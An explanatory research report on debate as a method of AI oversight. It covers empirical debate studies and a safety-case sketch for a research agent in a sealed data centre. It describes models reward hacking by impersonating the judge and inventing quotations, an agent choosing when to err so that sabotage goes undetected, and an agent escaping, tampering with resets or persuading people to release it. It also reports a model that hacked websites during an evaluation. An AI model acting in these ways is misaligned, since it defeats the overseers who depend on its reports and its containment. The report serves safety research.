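The paper proposes letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds as well as her error in a single round. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves a constant shift in place. An honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, but one who shifts every report by 1/(*d*√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch the shift of 1/2400. This takes more human work because the judge has to check every round in the window.

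The check catches only errors that are consistently in the same direction. Alice could instead raise her odd-numbered reports and lower her even-numbered ones if Q is 1, and do the opposite if it is −1. Her average error would stay near zero, and a reader who knew the pattern would learn just as much.

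## Do debates between real language models behave as the theory predicts?

The theory of debate makes or relies on five claims that researchers could test on language models. Judges should be more accurate after hearing two opposed debaters than after hearing one adviser. Stronger debaters should help judges more. Training a model to win debates should make its own answers more accurate. Under the older protocols, dishonest debaters should learn to build obfuscated arguments. The arguments that settle important questions should be stable enough for prover-estimator debate to reward them. Researchers have tested the first two claims repeatedly, and most tests of the third date from 2026. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the last two on language models.

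Most of the experiments use existing models that are prompted, not trained, to debate. These experiments can show how well judges handle the arguments today's models make, but they can't confirm or refute the theorems, which describe debaters near equilibrium.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge could not. The experiments usually compared debate with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

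In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged debates between other people and debates between GPT-4 models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and compared judges who saw the debates with judges who had no help.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
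|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 76% | 48% without help |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Language models | 88% | 60% without help |

GPT-4 was a poor debater. Judges rated how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people. It was also much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, so a lone GPT-4 adviser misled judges less than a human adviser. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that scored best with a judge. Judges became better at finding the truth, as the second claim predicts.

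In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model to win debates against itself, rather than only picking the best of several arguments from an unchanged model. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it should. The new study used a better-calibrated judge, and debate was still the only format in which judge accuracy improved significantly as the models arguing got stronger. But the debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the training could not make the model's own answers more honest.

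The hidden passage makes these results hard to apply to the theory. A judge who can't read a story learns a lot from anyone who quotes it, much as in economic models where debaters reveal evidence the judge lacks. The debate theorems instead concern a judge who lacks computing power or skill. When researchers let judges read the passage, debate helped less, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from the evidence debaters revealed and not from better checking of arguments.

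### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image reasoning where nothing was hidden from the judge, which was a weaker model than the debaters. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the hidden-text experiments. Stronger debaters still made judges modestly more accurate.

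Good experiments of this kind are difficult to design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a much weaker judge may be unable to follow the arguments at all, which would make its verdicts very noisy. The task must be hard enough that ordinary human feedback doesn't already work, but easy enough for training to get started.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their debates, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic, which is free to agree, comments on it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They tried five pairs of models. With their main prompts, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. (The score averages how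 well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.)

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while in the other two they were about equally good. Judges in those two pairs also checked the solution themselves much less often once a critic had spoken, and repeated its objections as evidence. This explanation is plausible, but Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish it. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. In a later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they describe the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found no meaningful benefit with smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini debating before GPT-5-nano.

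Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the five-pair study, where a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. These tasks probably didn't need many rounds to narrow down a dispute. For example, if a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can check it immediately. The experiments therefore support using a critic but barely test zooming.

Studies with human judges are somewhat more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after AI debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

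In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known technologies. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Human accuracy on two-option questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. The percentages correspond to 92 people, which is enough to show clearly that debate moved them towards the truth, but not that their final accuracy was better than guessing.

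Model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of similar judges, those who were outnumbered were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This is some evidence against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though the pattern reversed in panels of different models.

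### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between overseer and overseen. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Each model had one rating for general ability and others for its skill in particular oversight games.

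In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' rating stayed flat, so stronger debaters neither helped nor hurt the judge. This result fits the second claim less well than the hidden-text studies do, but it is reassuring that stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. They estimated the chance that every step succeeds when the total gap is 400 points:

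| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so a figure of 51.7% is barely better than chance. Random play almost never wins the other games, so their much lower figures can't be compared directly with debate's. The debate estimate also assumes that the fitted trends continue. It comes from prompted models, and training the debaters could raise or lower it.

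### What changes when the debaters train

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the theory. The team, from Google DeepMind, trained one Gemini model to play both Alice and Bob on competition mathematics. Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. A smaller model, which is not trained, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The rewards don't depend on the answer key. For comparison, the team also trained Alice alone with the same judge.

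Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

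That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when Alice trained alone and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. The gain over training alone is small, but it matters more that her accuracy lasted, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment. This is good evidence for the third claim, at least in mathematics. Nobody yet knows whether the claim holds for research advice, where a judge has much less to check an argument against.

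Training also overcame a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers. She soon learned to ignore it because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A model whose aim came from training rather than a prompt, or one that deliberately avoids reinforcement, would be a much harder test.

Kenton and colleagues checked whether play had settled by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving and there were no clear cycles. This is encouraging, because two learners can keep adapting to each other indefinitely without settling. But the matches can't show that play was near an equilibrium, because they don't include strategies that neither player had tried.

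Bob stopped improving early. To see whether he could do better, the team trained him with the answer key on a fixed set of Alice's solutions. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or too hard to change, for better criticism to earn more reward. If so, Bob could be close to his best reply to Alice under this judge and still be far from the honest critic people want.

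Bob also found ways to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think judge exploitation is the default outcome of debate training unless designers add restrictions like these. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

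So Alice can be honest even when Bob is dishonest. The theorems also guarantee only that Alice's answers are correct. But their proofs need Bob's objections to be accurate enough that a correct answer still gets Alice more reward, and a judge who believes Bob's bluffs weakens the link between correctness and reward.

### Does the critic have to train?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment examined the third claim without retraining any model. For each of 28 questions about coding, formal proofs and visual puzzles, the group sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then favoured the critiques that most lowered the judge's scores for the solutions, and the solutions that scored best despite those critiques. This approximates the equilibrium of a small game containing only the sampled moves, without relying on gradient descent to find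 it. But the game leaves out anything the models would not already have written. Generating the full set of samples, including rebuttals, cost about $500 per question.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone sometimes made them less accurate. Adding a critic generally helped. Adding a rebuttal helped further on coding and puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs. Choosing the critic's most damaging objections instead of typical ones made no measurable difference to accuracy.

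If that held in full training, the contest between debaters would matter less than the theory implies, and an ordinary prompted critic might be enough. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where untrained critics did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. Both results could be right, because a long training run gives Alice time to learn how to beat a fixed Bob, while picking the best of ten or twenty solutions does not. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the benefit may appear only under more pressure, and its samples were too noisy to rule out a small effect.

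### Critics of critics in mathematics

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a related arrangement to train a model that writes proofs. First they trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is a mathematician's. This leaves a loophole, because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right low score and invent the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as the meta-verifier rated them, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate.

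The proof-writing model then trained on the verifier's scores. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

Li and colleagues describe this as debate-like training. Like debate, it relies on a fault being easier to check once someone has named it than to find in the first place. The team eventually used this difference to replace human scoring. Many copies of the verifier searched each proof for faults, meta-verifiers voted on whether the faults were real, and the team used the results as labels for the last two rounds of training.

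But the verifier earned its reward by agreeing with experts, not by defeating the proof writer, so the models were not opponents and the debate theorems don't cover the scheme. It is closer to the prover-verifier games that start from known answers. Its success also doesn't show that critics can deal with obfuscation, because these proofs were short enough for the verifier to read every line, as in doubly-efficient debate.

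### The one trial of prover-estimator debate

Only one published experiment seems to have trained language models with prover-estimator debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions, with stronger commercial models in place of the human judge.

Guan and Hou's rewards differed from those in the theorems. In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob, the estimator, receives the negative of Alice's payoff. Guan and Hou instead trained Bob to match the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims, and rewarded Alice for exposing his errors and for reaching correct final answers. They updated Bob every round and Alice every fifth round, in line with the advice to keep Bob close to his best reply.

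Neither model learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's policy barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims strayed from the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave each a probability near 50%, even though he could read the passage. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days and did not solve the problem.

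The evidence is too weak to support Guan and Hou's conclusion that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with what gradient training can learn, and that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the results. The models barely changed during training, so they were nowhere near an equilibrium, and we can learn little from them about how models at equilibrium would behave. The experiment does show that the protocol needs models that can already break a question into sensible parts and estimate probabilities, and much stronger models might manage both.

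The trial did not test obfuscation either, since the debates were short and Guan and Hou had no set of arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. To reflect the stability requirement, they asked the substitute judge several times and took a majority vote. That reduces noise in the judge's answers but doesn't make an argument more stable. No published experiment appears to have measured ρ for real arguments or tested the newer protocol by Li and colleagues with language models.

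The human physics debates therefore remain the main evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in ordinary language. Trained models have so far won dishonestly by cruder methods that a careful judge could notice, such as bluffing, impersonation and length. Subtler methods may not have been necessary. Irving has said he hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to elicit obfuscated arguments.

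## How would a small error rate become a claim that a deployed system is safe?

Suppose debate training works as the theory predicts and produces a model that is wrong about only 1% of questions. Whether the model is safe still depends on its use, since a 1% error rate would be excellent for suggesting holiday destinations but terrible for running a power station. The developer has to argue that the error rate is low enough for a particular use, and a safety case sets out that argument so that other people can challenge it.

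A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting, such as "this system will not cause unacceptable harm here". Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence, such as a proof or a test result. They also list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Earlier safety case sketches for advanced AI dealt with models that are unable to do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop. Buhl and colleagues wrote the first detailed sketch for a model that could do serious harm but, because of its training, would not. Many of its details are hypothetical, and they leave the evidence blank where they have none.

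### A research agent in a sealed data centre

In the sketch, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a technical question and let it use the machines however it likes for perhaps 12 hours, and in that time it does one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

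The agent could do harm by escaping, hiding malicious code in its output, or sabotaging the research, for instance by faking data. Buhl and colleagues analyze only sabotage. The copy that answers questions would need its own safety case, because it could manipulate the researchers it talks to. The developers would also have to rule out the two copies secretly working together.

Buhl and colleagues chose this setting because it is plausibly low-stakes, meaning that a few bad actions can do only a little harm, whereas in a high-stakes setting a single bad action could be a catastrophe. Here the agent can affect the world only through its papers unless it breaks out, and the resets limit how long it can pursue a plan.

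### Four claims and their evidence

The argument has four main claims, and the developer needs all of them.

| Claim | Evidence on offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that efficient equilibrium strategies exist, and rewards that have levelled off | Evidence that the model isn't holding back and that training isn't stuck |
| At any such equilibrium, few answers are wrong | A proof about the debate protocol, and trial debates that test the judges | Evidence that small errors won't change the conclusions |
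| The error rate does not drift in use | Training that continues in use | Evidence that updates come often enough and reach every copy |
| That error rate is tolerable | An analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation of how many bad actions fit into one run | Evidence that the agent can't tamper with the set-up or coordinate across runs |

The evidence that training could find the equilibrium is weak. Buhl and colleagues point out that a computer can quickly solve a Stackelberg game whose strategies fit in a table, but acknowledge that debate is not such a game. They also raise as a defeater that a model might need enormous argument trees to express what it knows by intuition, which would make the equilibrium much harder to reach. They offer no evidence that exploration hacking is the main danger, leaving the box for it blank. They assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, and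 so set aside "gradient hacking", where a model manipulates its own training by exploiting how its weights respond.

The other blank box, for stability, is still blank. The proof about prover-estimator debate was also missing when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since supplied it.

### Training that continues in use

A model that was honest in training may not stay honest in use, because it may face unfamiliar questions or may have given honest answers only while it expected training to change it. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing to train it throughout deployment. The models debate every answer the system gives and every action the agent takes, and the developers update the weights after every *k* steps, using the same rewards as before. This keeps the agent under the same pressure to be truthful.

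The finished paper gets a stricter check. The developers train another version of the model to assess papers, hold *n* debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a bad paper, ten debates would let through only one bad paper in 1,024. But if a paper relies on a mistake that the judge makes every time, it will pass all ten. The rule can also reject good papers. If a good paper fails 5% of debates by chance, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

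The mathematical argument for continued training comes from Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause. (This ρ has nothing to do with the stability ρ of the debate theorems.) Let *k* be the delay, in decisions, before the system has learned from a given decision, and let T be the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to do almost as well as a fully aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most

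O(ρ*k*√T)

Suppose one bad decision costs at most £100 and the delay is ten decisions. Ignoring constants, the total shortfall is at most £100,000 over 10,000 decisions, or £10 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is at most £1 million, or £1 per decision. The system can still behave badly for a while whenever its inputs change, but retraining corrects it, and in a low-stakes setting these lapses do little harm.

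This bound assumes that the training rewards are perfect. If debate training leaves an error rate of ε′ even at equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues give the bound as

O(ρ*k*√T + ρε′T)

With ε′ at 1%, the new term adds £1 to the shortfall per decision, and running the system for longer does not reduce that £1. Continued training can correct drift but not mistakes that the judge rewards.

Nobody has proved even the first bound for neural networks. The standard proof requires a convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one with no separate valleys to get stuck in, and neural networks have non-convex losses. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway. If gradient descent fails to find the best possible model, that handicaps aligned and misaligned models alike, so it makes sense to compare the system with the best aligned model that training could find. Christiano wrote in 2021 that all the experiments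 he knew of were broadly consistent with this. The expectation is reasonable, but a bound that depends on it is a forecast about training rather than a guarantee.

A low-stakes setting does not rule out disaster either. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still ruin such a world one step at a time if people could not understand what each step did. Retraining helps only if the rewards penalise those steps, so Buhl and colleagues also need debate.

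### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with a 1% error rate, so we expect ten errors per run. Suppose also that it needs at least 30 bad actions to sabotage a paper without detection. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 30 or more errors occur in only about one run in five million, which makes the argument look very strong.

But an average error rate doesn't imply that the errors are independent. An agent that chose when to err could behave perfectly in two runs out of three and take 30 bad actions in the third. It would still average ten errors per run and would succeed in a third of its runs. It might pick the runs whose papers will help developers decide whether a new model is safe.

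In general, if a run averages *n*ε errors, the chance of at least Z errors can be as high as *n*ε/Z. The table compares this limit with the chance if errors are independent, for 1,000 actions and an error rate of 1%.

| Bad actions needed | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance per run if the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 300 | 1 in 2 |
| 30 | about 1 in 5 million | 1 in 3 |
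| 100 | effectively zero | 1 in 10 |

To keep the chance of 30 chosen errors below one in 10,000, the average error rate would have to be about three in a million. The theorem for prover-estimator debate allows a far higher rate in the drug example, where Alice can be wrong on up to 5% of questions. At that rate the agent could average 50 errors per run, enough to sabotage every paper.

Buhl and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and they propose using a probability distribution over the agent's error rate to calculate how many bad actions it can take. That calculation works only if the distribution accounts for runs with an error rate far above average, but the theorems bound only the average. Continued training doesn't solve this, because the judge may reward these errors.

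A guarantee on each question would help much more. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, repeated spot checks catch any given lie with 99% probability, and the agent can't predict which details they will cover. If the developers ran these checks on every action, even an agent that lied in all 1,000 would get only ten lies through on average. The chance of 30 getting through would be about one in five million, the same as if errors were independent. The checks would take 293 human judgements per action in the three-level example, or 293,000 per run. They would also require a sturdy argument for every correct action and a judge without blind spots. Still, the per-question guarantee is probably the best reason to prefer that protocol for a safety case.

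The number of bad actions that sabotage requires is also uncertain. Buhl and colleagues note that continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. The agent could also spread its sabotage over many runs, using statements that are misleading but not false. Resetting the data centre makes this harder, but the agent could interfere with the reset. Copies of the agent in different runs might coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what an identical model would do.

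### When one error is enough

The last two claims of the safety case both fail in a high-stakes setting, where a single error can cause unacceptable harm. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate makes at least one error almost certain over 1,000 actions, and retraining afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. The developer also needs some other assurance that the model isn't faking good behavior, because a model that waits for an opportunity to cause harm needs to misbehave only once.

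Lowering the error rate far enough looks hopeless with the existing theorems. To guarantee a less than 1% chance of any error in 1,000 actions, the average error rate would have to be one in 100,000. In the drug example, training would then have to bring play within about one ten-millionth of an equilibrium, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1.

Learning from experience cannot close the gap between a small error rate and a safe system. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that an agent which can learn only by trying actions cannot tell whether an untried one leads to "paradise or disaster". The paper proposes letting the agent ask for help from a supervisor, such as a doctor who oversees an AI doctor. This makes sense where the supervisor knows which actions are dangerous. Supervisors may not know this when the system outperforms them, and the system must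 also be willing to ask.

Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their argument in two ways. One is to hold the debates before the agent acts. The agent would propose many candidate actions, and something like continued training would keep the error rate among them low, so that errors could be corrected before they cause harm. Buhl and colleagues think this might be enough to prevent drift but would only partly make the remaining errors tolerable. Its value also depends on the errors being varied, because proposing more candidates achieves little if the agent builds the same hidden flaw into all of them.

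They also hope that evidence for the first two claims might support the last two. For example, a method for finding contexts in which a model would misbehave could help rule out exploration hacking. It could also generate training data that closely resembles real use, leaving the model less room to change its behaviour. They think a proven limit on a model's error rate should make people take seriously the possibility that it has no harmful aims at all. They suggest that people may also be better at spotting severe errors than trivial ones, in which case the remaining errors would be minor.

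That last suggestion is plausible for honest mistakes. It is much less convincing for a system that looks for severe errors people would miss, and the safety case has to cover such a system. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in either hope.

They also argue that a low-stakes safety case would be valuable by itself, because developers could use early, carefully contained systems for research on how to align later ones. But even if the systems run in a sealed data centre, their research is not low-stakes if people act on it. If one false paper persuaded a company to release a dangerous model, a single error would have caused a disaster, even if the system wrote the paper through many small actions. So the developers would have to treat each paper as one piece of evidence and check important results in other ways.

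### Objections and replies

One commenter on UK AISI's agenda did not expect debate to work, but was glad that the team had arrived at subproblems that would be useful anyway. The team had intended this, and Pfau says in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that he hopes the same subproblems would matter if researchers replaced debate with another way of overseeing strong models. Most of the structure would still matter, since any training method needs convergence, protection against drift, and rewards that favour the truth. Stability is more specific to debate, so progress on it would be less useful if people abandoned debate.

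Another commenter, on the forum version of the sketch, argued that the sketch moves most of the difficulty into exploration guarantees. A complete guarantee would require the AI to reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even a password that it would never find by trial and error. The commenter thought ensuring this would be nearly as hard as aligning the AI. The objection is strong against a worst-case guarantee. A guarantee about average payoff is less demanding, but it allows rare errors that the AI chooses to make.

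The most practical objection came from a third commenter, who expected the set-up to fail because the debaters, perhaps together with the model that simulates the judge, would persuade someone to let them out. One of the authors agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and that they had not stressed enough that persuasion could undo the set-up or that the agent might interfere with its own continued training inside the data centre. The author called this part a "stop-gap", because the team ultimately wants to cover high-stakes settings.

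Later events have strengthened this objection. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report of that name, a model in one of the company's own evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review that it began after problems at OpenAI. Developers can evidently believe that a system is isolated when it isn't, although this was an evaluation environment rather than the sealed data centre of the sketch.

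The commenter and the author disagreed mainly about how long AI will be strong enough to help with alignment research but not strong enough to defeat its containment. The commenter doubted that there would be much of a usable period. The author was more optimistic, and expected debate to be important during that period for catching subtle sabotage, while monitoring and security dealt with cruder attacks. Another commenter urged the team to decide early which questions to ask such a system, because once it exists, people will also use it to make AI more capable.

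A safe system might also be too limited to compete. A debate protocol could decline questions that take human judges too far beyond their experience. In the discussion, one participant compared this to using Newtonian physics while knowing roughly where it stops working, even if the AI has already discovered the better theory. The AI would have knowledge that people couldn't safely use. That is acceptable if nobody needs the better theory urgently, but it could be fatal in a contest with AIs that have no such restriction.

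Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. In the forum version, they add that they "aren't confident that the holes can be patched".

### Incentive arguments in company reports

AI companies have since begun to publish arguments about the safety of real systems, some of which include claims about which behavior training rewards. Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), a forerunner of Anthropic's work, outlined three possible kinds of safety case for future models, including an "incentives analysis". Grosse wrote that none of the three fully succeeded in dealing with the risk of sabotage.

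In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that it presented as a roughly complete case about the risk from misaligned AI, and said it knew of no other such document from a leading developer. According to the summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the work took six months and involved hundreds of people, and the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for today's models. Working on a real deployment also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, which is a reason to expect the debate sketch to change a good deal if someone tries to complete it.

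Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the tasks used in reinforcement learning are too narrow to give the model much reason to seek power. Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow". It therefore gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, extensive information about each training environment and had it score how likely the environment was to reward seeking power or pursuing broad goals in the outside world. No environment scored above 18 on a scale from 0 to 100, excluding a small minority where the scoring failed.

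In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues aim to show that training rewards honesty so reliably that a model near equilibrium must be honest, whereas Anthropic argues that training does not reward a particular kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic's claim is easier to check but supports a weaker conclusion, because a model can acquire an aim that nothing in its training directly rewarded. The check also depends on another Anthropic model's judgement. Anthropic treats the argument as one piece of evidence among several, alongside experience with earlier models and tests of the finished one.

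Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, repeated the check and added a manual review of the highest-scoring environments, which found nothing concerning. It also describes how misalignment could arise without leaving detectable signs in the later stages of training. A model might keep bad behaviour from its initial training on text, generalise badly from individually harmless examples, or deliberately produce harmless-looking data. Anthropic also screens environments for flaws that let a model earn reward by cheating, but admits that this screening missed some before training began. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for its previous models.

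Anthropic's August 2026 report relies more on detection. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report's most important claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If so, finding no signs of severe misalignment is evidence that there is little of it. thezvi accepts the claim for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice every sign, given how long the unintended internet access went undetected. Anthropic rated the risk as "low" instead of "very low" because it had become less certain.
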